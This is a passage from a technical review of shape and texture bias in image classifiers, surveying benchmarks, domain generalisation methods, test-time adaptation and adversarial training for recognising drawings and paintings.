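Training does little to make a network learn whole shapes if small details are enough to classify the training photographs. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) measured how well a network can classify images using only small details. They built BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that never combines information from distant parts of an image before it scores the classes.

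BagNet replaces most of ResNet-50's three-by-three filters with filters one pixel wide, so each of its final features depends on only a small square patch. Brendel and Bethge made versions with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. The network turns each patch into 2,048 numbers, calculates from them how strongly the patch supports each class, and averages this support over all patches:

score(*c*) = (1/*N*) Σ *w*_c · *h*(*x*_p), summed over the *N* patches *x*_p,

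where *h* is the part of the network that describes a patch and *w*_c is the list of weights for class *c*. A patch's position does not appear in the formula. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

BagNet's five best guesses included the right class for 87.6% of ImageNet images (its top-5 accuracy) when it used 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of a 224-by-224 image. With 17-pixel patches, it matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of about 80%. Some of the details it used were outside the object. For example, it often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

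A model can do well on ImageNet while ignoring how an object's parts are arranged, though this does not prove that ordinary networks ignore it. VGG-16 comes close, since its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when an algorithm scrambled the images into texture. But deeper networks, including ResNet-50, responded more to combinations of distant parts. Brendel and Bethge predicted, but did not test, that networks trained on photographs would fail on cartoon-like images, which lack the local details such networks have learned.

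### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues then removed the useful textures from the training data. They repainted every ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. The repainted lemur keeps its outline, but its surface no longer indicates its class. The table gives top-5 accuracy in per cent for networks trained and tested on ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet.

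| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

Small patches are far less useful for classifying the repainted images, even for a network trained on them. ResNet-50 had to use larger structures, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. Since the architecture was unchanged, the texture bias must have come largely from the training images.

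Geirhos and colleagues also credit the shape-based representation with better resistance to noise and better object detection, but these gains may come more from the mixture of training images than from shape bias itself. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, the ordinary ResNet-50 had an error score of 76.7, where lower is better. Training only on stylised images gave 77.3, while training on both stylised and ordinary images gave 69.3. Average precision in object detection was 70.7, 70.6 and 74.0 respectively. The network trained only on stylised images had the 81% shape bias, yet it did no better than the ordinary network on either measure.

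### How cropping and colour affect the bias

Part of the texture bias comes from random cropping, a routine step in training. Networks usually train on random crops of each photograph, some covering as little as 8% of it, and a crop that small may contain fur but no outline. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that using centre crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

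They also tested whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made up of small copies of another letter, with either the large or the small letter as the correct answer. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. A network that used a local form of attention instead of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, close to the 23.2% of a comparable ResNet-50.

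Changes to the training images had a much larger effect. The next table shows the results as Hermann and colleagues added one change after another to the training of a ResNet-50. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns give top-1 accuracy.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5 | 22.4 | 76.6 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 28.1 | 76.9 |
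| + blur | 30.7 | 29.0 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 29.8 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 30.9 | 73.5 |
| + more frequent distortion | 55.2 | 30.4 | 72.0 |
| + three times as much training | 62.2 | 30.5 | 71.1 |

Shape bias more than tripled, but accuracy on sketches levelled off near 31%. Colour distortion alone accounted for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches, while raising shape bias only slightly. ImageNet-Sketch is black and white, so a network that has learned not to depend on colour has an advantage there regardless of how much it relies on shape. In the last four rows, shape bias rose by 26 points and sketch accuracy by less than one. However, accuracy on photographs fell by nearly five points over the same rows, so greater shape bias may have improved sketch recognition enough to offset a general decline in accuracy.

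### Do networks really depend on texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They make three objections to the cue-conflict images and the way people responded to them:

- The "texture" often includes shapes. A clock texture, for instance, may contain recognisable pieces of clock.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture class takes up more of the image.
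- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Geirhos and colleagues' own control experiment gives the second objection some support. The networks' texture bias was less pronounced when texture filled only the object's silhouette and the background stayed white. The third objection is harder to assess because the trials with different instructions used the same icons.

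Burgert and colleagues also argue that a conflict test shows which cue is more conspicuous, which may not be the cue a network needs. They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape (the contours of individual parts). They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories, and the people chose from written names instead of icons.

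The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each kept.

| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
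| DeiT (vision transformer) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted by cutting images into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce the dependence. The result also counts against treating ResNet-50 as a large BagNet. The pieces are about 37 pixels wide, and shuffling them would not affect a classifier that only tallied their contents. ResNet-50 must use features that extend across the pieces, unless the new seams between them caused the errors.

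The comparison between shape and texture is uneven, though. On Burgert and colleagues' own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, whereas shuffling the image in 36 pieces left only about 18% of the shape. A network could easily lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling removes more. Most of the images were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence, so they may have contained plenty of other cues for a network to use when one was weakened. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot isolate the cues completely and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

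Either account could explain why networks fail on drawings. A line drawing loses far more texture than the smoothing filter removes, and its contours often differ from a photograph's too. A network that relied on the precise contours of paws and legs would do poorly on drawings even if it did not use fur texture.

### Vision-language models and image generators

Burgert and colleagues found that CLIP came closest to people in their tests, and they suggest that learning from captions encourages a more human-like use of visual cues. The evidence for this is thin, because DeiT, which learned without captions, was only about three points behind CLIP on local shape, and CLIP also trained on far more varied images.

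CLIP's shape bias also depends on how the user words the classes. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, measured a shape bias of 80% with one caption per class and 57% with a combination of 80 captions. Both tests used the same image network, so a model's shape bias depends partly on how people use it.

Their main subject was text-to-image models, which normally produce a picture from a description. Jaini and colleagues turned three of them into classifiers. For Imagen and Stable Diffusion, the procedure is to add random noise to the test image and have the model reconstruct it once for each class, guided by a caption such as "A bad photo of a cat". The class whose reconstruction lies closest to the original wins. In symbols, the chosen class is

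*ŷ* = argmin_k E[ *w*_t ‖*x* − *x̃*(*x*_t, *k*, *t*)‖² ],

where *x* is the test image, *x*_t is the same image with noise of level *t* added, and *x̃* is the model's reconstruction for class *k*. The average E runs over random noise and noise levels, with *w*_t setting how much each level counts. Parti, the third model, builds an image piece by piece and gives the probability of the test image under each caption directly.

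These generative classifiers had a shape bias of 92% to 99%, the same range as individual people. Jaini and colleagues also tested them on 17 collections of altered or unusual images. The table shows both measures.

| Model | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on the 17 collections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99 | 71 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93 | 69 |
| Parti | 92 | 58 |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 87 | 80 |
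| CLIP, one caption per class | 80 | 55 |
| ResNet-50, noise added in training and testing | 78 | 43 |
| CLIP, 80 captions per class | 57 | 71 |
| ResNet-50, noise added in training | 57 | 57 |
| ViT-L, a smaller vision transformer | 42 | 73 |
| ResNet-50 | 21 | 56 |

Shape bias and accuracy can vary separately. ViT-L followed shape less than half as often as Imagen but was slightly more accurate, and CLIP became much more accurate when its shape bias fell. The accuracy column does not measure performance on artwork, because only one of the 17 collections consists of sketches and 12 contain graded distortions such as blur or noise.

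Jaini and colleagues suspect that the added noise causes the high shape bias, because it hides fine detail and leaves the overall form. Adding similar noise to ResNet-50's training images raised its shape bias from 21% to 57% but its accuracy by only one point. Noise can't be the whole explanation, since Parti has a shape bias of 92% without added noise.

### Is the fault in the learned representation?

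Boulton and Hall (2019) argue in *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations* that the main problem is a network's representation, the list of features its final layer uses to choose a class. If the features mostly describe texture, a better way of separating them will not group drawn horses with photographed ones.

To test this, Boulton and Hall compared elaborate training methods with a very crude one on PACS. In the final layer of AlexNet, each class has a list of weights *w*_i, which can be pictured as a direction. The layer calculates *w*_i · *x* + *b*_i for an image with features *x*, and the network picks the class with the highest value. In the crude method, Boulton and Hall set these weights to random values and kept them fixed while the rest of the network trained. The earlier layers then had to learn to give every horse features that lay in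 the "horse" direction, but a photograph and a sketch could lie at different distances along it.

The network with the random layer averaged 70.0% accuracy over the four held-out styles, up from 67.7% for the ordinary AlexNet. MLDG, which repeatedly treats one of its training styles as if it were new, also averaged 70.0%, while the more complex MetaReg reached 72.6%. The random-layer network was the most accurate on sketches, with 63.0% against MetaReg's 59.3%. On paintings it scored 60.3%, slightly below the ordinary AlexNet and well below MetaReg's 69.8%. Every method remained much less accurate on artwork than on photographs.

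The experiment shows that elaborate training methods performed little better than a simple one, but it doesn't isolate the representation as the cause. MLDG and the random-layer method also change the earlier layers, so both alter the features. The random-layer network also started from the trained AlexNet's weights, so some of its gain may come from the additional training.

Boulton and Hall support their argument with a comparison of distances, taken from the Bath group's 2015 paper. Pictures of one class in two depictions tend to lie further apart than pictures of two classes in one depiction. For example,

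distance(photographed horse, drawn horse) > distance(drawn horse, drawn Eiffel Tower).

Pencil drawings are mostly white whatever they show, while a photograph has colour almost everywhere, so drawings of two different objects can be closer in pixel values than a drawing and a photograph of the same object. These distances show that the task is hard, but they compare raw pixels rather than a network's features. A good representation could still place the drawing closer to the photograph of the same object.

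Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, found that a network trained on images alone produced features with low similarity across styles, especially for paintings, sketches and quick doodles. They then added a training goal of making the similarities between images match those between written descriptions of the images' classes. This made the features more alike across styles and raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 10.6% to 15.0% for networks trained on TinyImageNet, a small collection of photographs. Accuracy on TinyImageNet itself also rose by 6.9 points, so much of the gain on ImageNet-R may reflect a better classifier overall.

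Other evidence suggests that networks encode more shape information than they use to classify images. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the shape or texture class of cue-conflict images from AlexNet's internal features. Accuracy was 77.9% for shape and 65.6% for texture, even though AlexNet itself classified the images by texture more often than by shape. Shape was harder to identify from the features in later layers. At least for these images, part of the problem is how the network uses its features, but classifiers trained this way may not work on drawings.

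### What a high shape bias says about recognising artwork

A model with a high shape bias usually follows an object's outline rather than its texture when the two conflict. It therefore lacks the complete dependence on texture that would make it fail on line drawings. But it may still recognise few shapes, because shape bias is calculated only from answers that match one of the two cues. Hermann and colleagues' most shape-biased ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 62.2% but named the correct shape in only 38.3% of the images.

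Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested whether shape bias predicts robustness, meaning which of several otherwise similar models performs best on unusual images. They compared 48 ResNet-50 models that had the same architecture but were trained differently, all without outside data. They tested the models on ordinary photographs, corrupted or difficult photographs, adversarial attacks, and a group of three datasets, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet.

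Gavrikov and Keuper found that neither shape bias nor the other biases they measured could predict performance across all these tests. Models with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Hermann and colleagues had found instead that, among 16 architectures trained in the same way, the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that comparing different architectures can produce such correlations even when shape bias isn't the cause, and many of the earlier correlations disappeared when they held the architecture fixed. Their overall finding doesn't rule out a narrower link between shape bias and performance on artwork, such as the early gains on sketches in Hermann and colleagues' experiment.

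Cue-conflict images are also an easier test of shape than most art. They are made from photographs, so they keep the object's proportions and most of its outline, whereas a caricature or a child's drawing changes both. A model may also label an image "cat" because of one pointed ear, regardless of where the ear sits relative to the eyes and body. A model can therefore have a high shape bias without using how the parts are arranged. A newer measure, the Configural Shape Score, tests this more directly.

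## Which training methods help a classifier that has seen few drawings?

The training images largely determine which cues a network uses, so changing the training may improve its recognition of artwork. A higher shape bias does not necessarily lead to better recognition, so researchers need to test each method on real drawings and paintings.

### Distorting the training photographs

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the original images. If a photograph of a horse keeps its label after its colours and surfaces change, the network is less likely to depend on them.

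AugMix applies short random sequences of simple operations to a photograph, such as shifting it, cutting the number of brightness levels or inverting its bright pixels. It then blends the results with the original. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced alongside ImageNet-R, produces stranger distortions:

1. Take a network that normally returns a photograph almost unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues used one that compresses and restores images and another that raises their resolution.
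2. Damage it at random, for instance by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign.
3. Pass a training photograph through the damaged network. The horse is still there, but its colours and textures have changed.
4. Train the classifier on the clean and distorted photographs together.

The table shows top-1 accuracy in per cent. The photographs come from the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R.

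| Network and training | Photographs | ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 92.1 | 36.1 | 56.0 |
| + random speckle noise | 91.9 | 37.9 | 54.0 |
| + AugMix | 92.9 | 41.1 | 51.8 |
| + photographs repainted in artistic styles | 91.1 | 41.5 | 49.6 |
| + DeepAugment | 92.5 | 42.2 | 50.3 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 (a larger network), standard | 93.2 | 41.3 | 51.9 |

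AugMix raised accuracy on renditions by 5.0 points and DeepAugment by 6.1. Together they raised it by 10.7 points, nearly the sum of the two gains, so they seem to correct largely different mistakes. Accuracy on photographs hardly changed, so the improvement was specific to renditions. Still, the best of these networks misclassified more than half of the images in ImageNet-R, and using a larger network helped about as much as AugMix.

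Hendrycks and colleagues report that DeepAugment also works with untrained, randomly built image-to-image networks, so it doesn't need to imitate art. It probably helps by making texture and colour unreliable in general. None of the augmentation methods they tested helped much when a classifier trained on North American shop fronts had to classify French ones, whose architecture differs.

### Finding people in paintings

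Style transfer can also produce training data for object detection, where labelled art is especially scarce because someone has to draw a box around every object. In *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer*, Kadish, Risi and Løvlie (2021) took 58,672 photographs of people from COCO, a collection with boxes already drawn, and repainted each one in the style of a painting. The people stayed in the same places, so the existing boxes still fitted. The researchers then trained a detector on these images and tested it on People-Art, the Bath group's collection of artwork with labelled people.

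The detector reached an average precision of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, without training on any labelled artwork. Average precision is higher when a detector misses fewer people and raises fewer false alarms. The version used here, AP50, counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The best earlier score was 0.58, and the Bath group's 2015 attempt had reached 0.40. When the required overlap was 75%, the new detector scored only 0.33, so it often found a person without placing the box accurately.

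It is unclear how much of the ten-point gain came from the repainting. Kadish and colleagues also used a newer detector with a larger network than some earlier work had used, and they compared its results with published scores, not with those of the same detector trained on the original photographs. Starting from a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet brought no significant improvement.

The detector missed stick figures and people in highly abstract pictures. Kadish and colleagues point out that style transfer changes colour and texture but barely alters shapes, so the detector's training images included no people with a stick figure's proportions. The same limit applies to any augmentation that keeps the contours of a photograph.

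### Penalising evidence from small patches

A training method can discourage a network from relying on small details without altering the photographs. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, the paper in which Wang and colleagues introduced ImageNet-Sketch, does this with a second, much simpler classifier attached to an early layer. This side classifier predicts the object in the whole image from the features of one small patch at a time. If it succeeds, the patch alone is enough to identify the class.

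The two classifiers then train against each other. The side classifier learns to get better at guessing from patches, while the early layer learns to produce features that make it fail. At the same time, the full network still has to name the object correctly. It minimises

ℓ(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) − (λ/*N*) Σ ℓ(*h*(*g*(*x*)_p), *y*), summed over the *N* patches *p*,

where *g* is the early layer, *f* the rest of the network, *h* the side classifier and ℓ a measure of how wrong a prediction is. The minus sign means that the network does better when the side classifier does worse, and λ sets how much this counts. Wang and colleagues trained the network normally first and switched the penalty on afterwards.

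On PACS, the network trained with the basic version of the penalty averaged 71.3% accuracy, against 67.0% for the published AlexNet baseline. On the sketches in PACS, it scored 62.6%, against 54.0%. On ImageNet-Sketch, where the network trains only on photographs, accuracy rose from 12.0% to just 13.1%. The penalised network correctly named 1,617 drawings that AlexNet had missed, but misnamed 1,098 that AlexNet had got right.

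Some of the corrected mistakes fit the theory. AlexNet had mistaken a drawn stethoscope for a hook and an Afghan hound for a mop, apparently because of the stethoscope's curve and the hound's long hair. But the penalised network mistook three keyboards for crossword puzzles, and two of those keyboards had missing keys. Wang and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples illustrate the theory but don't show how often it holds.

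The penalty may be weak because its patches are small. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide, and BagNet showed that patches of 17 or 33 pixels contain much more evidence about the class. A network can therefore keep the penalty low and still rely on a larger piece of fur. Moving the penalty to the second layer helped on the PACS sketches but not on ImageNet-Sketch. Adding extra augmentation to the basic penalty raised ImageNet-Sketch accuracy to 14.9%, a larger gain than the penalty alone had brought.

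### Looking for features that several styles share

A collection such as PACS has labels for style as well as class. Many domain generalisation algorithms use them to look for features that identify a horse in photographs, paintings and cartoons alike, in the hope that these features will also work for sketches. They differ mainly in how they define "shared":

- CORAL penalises differences between the features of two styles *a* and *b*. It compares their means μ and covariances *C* (how the features vary together), which amounts to adding ‖μ_a − μ_b‖² + ‖*C*_a − *C*_b‖² to the training loss.
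- DANN trains a side network to guess an image's style from its features, and trains the main network to make that guess fail.
- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one for every style.
- Group DRO gives extra weight to the styles on which the network makes the most serious errors.

Matching features across styles can make a classifier worse. If one style contains mostly horses and another mostly houses, their average features should differ, and forcing them to match may make the classifier confuse horses with houses. C-DANN, a variant of DANN, therefore matches features separately within each class.

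The obvious alternative is to put all the styles in one pile and ignore the style labels. Researchers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, and it simply minimises the average error over the *n* training images:

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*_i), *y*_i).

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had developed dozens of specialised algorithms but had tested them with different networks, data splits and amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testing program, DomainBed, to compare them fairly (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2021). It covers seven image collections, including PACS and DomainNet.

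For the collections of real images, DomainBed starts every algorithm from the same ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, and uses the same augmentation. For each algorithm and held-out style, it tries 20 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. It repeats the study three times with new random choices, so that a lucky setting is less likely to decide the result. With 14 algorithms, this meant training 58,000 models.

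No algorithm beat plain training by more than one point on average, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The table shows percentage accuracy on unseen styles. Its figures come from the first version of the study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), which covered nine algorithms. The last column averages all seven collections.

| Algorithm | PACS | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
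| Plain training (ERM) | 85.7 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
| CORAL | 86.0 | 41.8 | 67.2 |
| MLDG | 84.8 | 41.8 | 66.8 |
| DANN | 84.6 | 38.4 | 66.4 |
| C-DANN | 82.8 | 38.9 | 66.1 |
| IRM | 84.4 | 35.7 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO | 84.1 | 33.7 | 65.5 |

CORAL beat plain training by 0.3 points on PACS, which is less than the uncertainty in the plain-training score. IRM and Group DRO did clearly worse than plain training on DomainNet. DANN also did poorly, even when it matched features within each class.

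How researchers chose among the 20 settings affected accuracy more than which of the better algorithms they used. On PACS, plain training scored 85.7% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using held-back images from the training styles, 83.3% when they held out one training style at a time, and 87.1% when they used images from the test style. The last method uses test data, so they do not count it as a valid test. Because this choice matters so much, they consider an algorithm incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

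Plain training did not beat every published score on PACS. In the 2021 version it reached 85.5%, against 87.8% for an algorithm called RSC, and it came out ahead only on the average over several collections. Its scores are close to those of specialised algorithms partly because many of them become plain training when a penalty is set to zero, so a search over settings can bring them close to it. The usual caveat about PACS also applies, because these networks learned from three styles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves ask why anyone would expect a network that has seen only photographs to classify cartoons, when collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier.

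### What later work made of it

DomainBed tuned the algorithms fairly, but *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) points out that it may have understated many of them by picking the wrong settings, because a model can do well on held-back images from the training styles and badly on a new style. For PACS, though, the 2020 figures suggest that better settings wouldn't have changed the ranking much. Even with settings chosen on the test style, the best specialised algorithm scored 87.2%, against 87.1% for plain training.

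*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) notes that most specialised algorithms do beat plain training on toy problems, such as recognising handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to their value. The researcher knows exactly which feature the algorithm should ignore in such a problem, but nobody has worked out which features it should ignore when the difference is between a painting and a sketch.

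Researchers still used DomainBed's protocol in 2026, for example in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), and papers on newer methods report gains of more than one point. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives results for each style of PACS. The table's last column is the standard deviation of each method's four scores, which shows how uneven they are.

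| Method | PACS average | Sketches | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 83.8 | 77.1 | 8.0 |
| CORAL | 83.5 | 77.1 | 7.5 |
| SAGM | 86.4 | 81.0 | 6.4 |
| DynMoE | 85.2 | 71.7 | 10.0 |
| GMoE | 87.3 | 76.7 | 8.2 |

GMoE has the best average across the four styles, 3.5 points above plain training, but is no better on sketches. DynMoE also has a higher average than plain training, although it is more than five points worse on sketches. SAGM, which looks for weights that still work when changed slightly, improves on sketches, though its sketch score varied by several points between runs. Because a method can raise the average without improving on every style, *DGSAM* (2025) reports the spread across test styles next to the average, which DomainBed did not do.

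Some of these gains may come from architecture, because GMoE and DynMoE are mixture-of-experts models, which send different inputs to different parts of the network. The gains are also less certain because the score for plain training fell from 85.7% in 2020 to 83.8% here, a drop of 1.9 points, which is more than half of GMoE's lead.

### Fine-tuning and weight interpolation

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific set of images. Fine-tuning CLIP only on photographs may make it better at classifying photographs and worse at classifying renditions, because the new training corrects only mistakes on photographs. If fur helps to separate the photographed classes, the network will give fur more weight, even if this makes it worse at classifying drawings.

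Suppose a simple classifier uses two cues, outline and fur, and labels an image "cat" when their weighted sum is above zero. One test image is a photograph of a cat whose outline is broken up by shadow (outline −0.5, fur 1). The other is a drawing of a cat (outline 1, fur −0.5). These numbers are invented.

| Weights for outline and fur | Photograph | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained: 3 and 1 | −0.5 (wrong) | 2.5 (right) |
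| Fine-tuned on photographs: 1 and 3 | 2.5 (right) | −0.5 (wrong) |
| Halfway between: 2 and 2 | 1.0 (right) | 1.0 (right) |

The last row is an example of weight interpolation, which mixes the two sets of weights:

θ = (1 − α) θ_pretrained + α θ_finetuned.

θ stands for all the weights in the model. The mixed model is the pretrained model when α = 0 and the fine-tuned model when α = 1. In the example, it classifies both images correctly for any α between 1/6 and 5/6, although neither original model does. It is no slower to run, because it is a single network.

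A real network is not a simple weighted sum, so the halfway point may not work. Mixing two networks that started from different random weights usually fails, because the same weight may serve a different function in each. Interpolation is more plausible after fine-tuning, since one network started from the other's weights. Choosing α is still difficult. Using only photographs to choose it may give a value too close to the fine-tuned model, while using the test drawings would repeat the mistake that DomainBed was built to prevent.

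The closest measured evidence on averaging pretrained weights with fine-tuned ones comes from a related method, DiWA, which averages the weights of 18 fine-tuned models. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) compares plain training with DiWA and with an ensemble that averages the models' predictions. Both generally do better than plain training on DomainBed's collections, but they require training all those models. Because DiWA only averages fine-tuned models with one another, its results support averaging weights but don't show how much the pretrained weights would add on renditions. Mixout uses one model and repeatedly resets some of its weights to their pretrained values during fine-tuning. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) has a similar aim but updates only a small selection of the weights.

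Keeping the pretrained features is useful only if they already cover drawings. CLIP's features cover them much better than those of a network pretrained on ImageNet. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) freezes the pretrained network and trains only the layers after it. With plain training, this setup scores 93.2% on PACS photographs but 37.6% on sketches, far below the 77.1% in the table above. The two experiments may not use the same network, but their results differ by about 40 points on sketches and less than three on photographs, which suggests that features learned from photographs needed to change. The paper's method raises the PACS average by about two points in this frozen setting.

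### Adapting to the test images

Test-time adaptation, which learns from the unlabelled test images, needs no change to the original training. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) is a widely used version for CLIP. It replaces the words "a photo of a" with adjustable vectors, known as a prompt, and treats each test image as follows:

1. Make many randomly altered copies of the image, such as crops.
2. Let CLIP classify each copy, and keep only the copies on which it is most confident.
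3. Average the class probabilities over these copies and calculate the entropy, H = −Σ *p*_k ln *p*_k, where *p*_k is the average probability of class *k*. Entropy is low when the copies agree on one class.
4. Adjust the prompt to lower the entropy, classify the image, and reset the prompt before the next one.

The table shows how many points TPT and some of the other methods that Huang and colleagues tested in 2026 added to CLIP's accuracy.

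| Method | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT: adjusts the prompt | +2.1 | +2.5 | +1.9 |
| ZERO: confident copies vote, nothing is adjusted | +2.2 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
| TPS: shifts each class's vector | +3.6 | +5.3 | +4.2 |
| ECALP: compares each image with earlier ones | +3.5 | +3.7 | +5.7 |
| C-TPT: aims for better-judged confidence | −0.8 | −2.3 | −2.1 |
| BCA: updates its estimates of each class | +1.4 | +1.3 | −10.3 |

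TPT helped with photographs about as much as with renditions, so it did little specifically for style. ZERO did almost as well by taking a vote, which suggests that most of TPT's benefit comes from using several copies of the image. Huang and colleagues reached the same conclusion by changing one thing at a time. Using more copies added 3.8 points to TPT's accuracy with a single adjustment. Raising the number of adjustments from one to 20 added about four points but took 15 times as long. TPT's starting accuracy in that test matches its score on ImageNet-A, so both gains probably apply to difficult photographs rather than artwork.

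The reset in the fourth step is essential. When Huang and colleagues let TPT's adjustments build up from one image to the next, its accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%. The method has no labels, so it can only make CLIP more confident in its existing predictions. If CLIP confidently classifies a drawn Afghan hound as a mop, the adjustment strengthens the mistake and, without the reset, carries it over to later images.

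*Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) traces CLIP's mistakes on unfamiliar images to two causes. The images' vectors can shift away from those of their class names, and irrelevant content such as a blue background can outweigh the object. The method corrects for both before CLIP learns from its own guesses. It raised CLIP's average accuracy from 24.5% to 32.2% on photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar damage. Noise alters fine detail but leaves the object's shape intact, so the method may not produce a similar gain on artwork.

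A classifier also often receives artwork in a mix of styles. Yi, Pan and colleagues (2025) observe in *MINT* that different classes in ImageNet-R differ from photographs in different ways, so one adjusted prompt may not suit them all. For example, an adjustment that helps with tattoos could be useless for embroidery. Their method stores a bank of small adjustments and combines those that best match each new image.

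## Does resistance to adversarial attack bring robustness to style?

Adversarial training also changes what a network learns from photographs, by teaching it to withstand tiny alterations designed to mislead it. Networks trained this way are only slightly better at recognising drawings, even though they follow shape more often than texture, and the gain disappears as the training gets stronger.

### Two tests with one name

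An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen so that a model gets it wrong but people do not. Altering images produces a very different test from choosing them.

In the first test, a network *f* receives an image *x* with the correct label *y*, and the tester looks for the change δ to the pixel values that makes the network's error as large as possible within a fixed budget ε:

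δ\* = argmax ℓ(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. This δ\* is called an adversarial perturbation. There are several ways to measure its size, ‖δ‖. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 1/255 lets each value move by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers use the same worst-case idea to test networks with explicit parts and to search for misleading camera angles.

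Adversarial training means learning from such inputs. For each training image, the program approximates the worst change within the budget, then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the resulting error:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ].

The second test uses ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so it has no δ or budget. In tests by Gavrikov and Keuper, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.03% on it, as expected. A ResNet-50 from a separate training run scored 1.85%, so most of these photographs are also hard for similar networks.

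### More shape bias, little gain on sketches

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared three ordinary networks with adversarially trained versions of them. On the cue-conflict images, the ordinary networks followed shape about 25% of the time and the adversarially trained ones about 67%. They also tested the networks on photographs reduced to pure black and white. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on these from 17.0% to 53.9%, but GoogLeNet's by only one percentage point.

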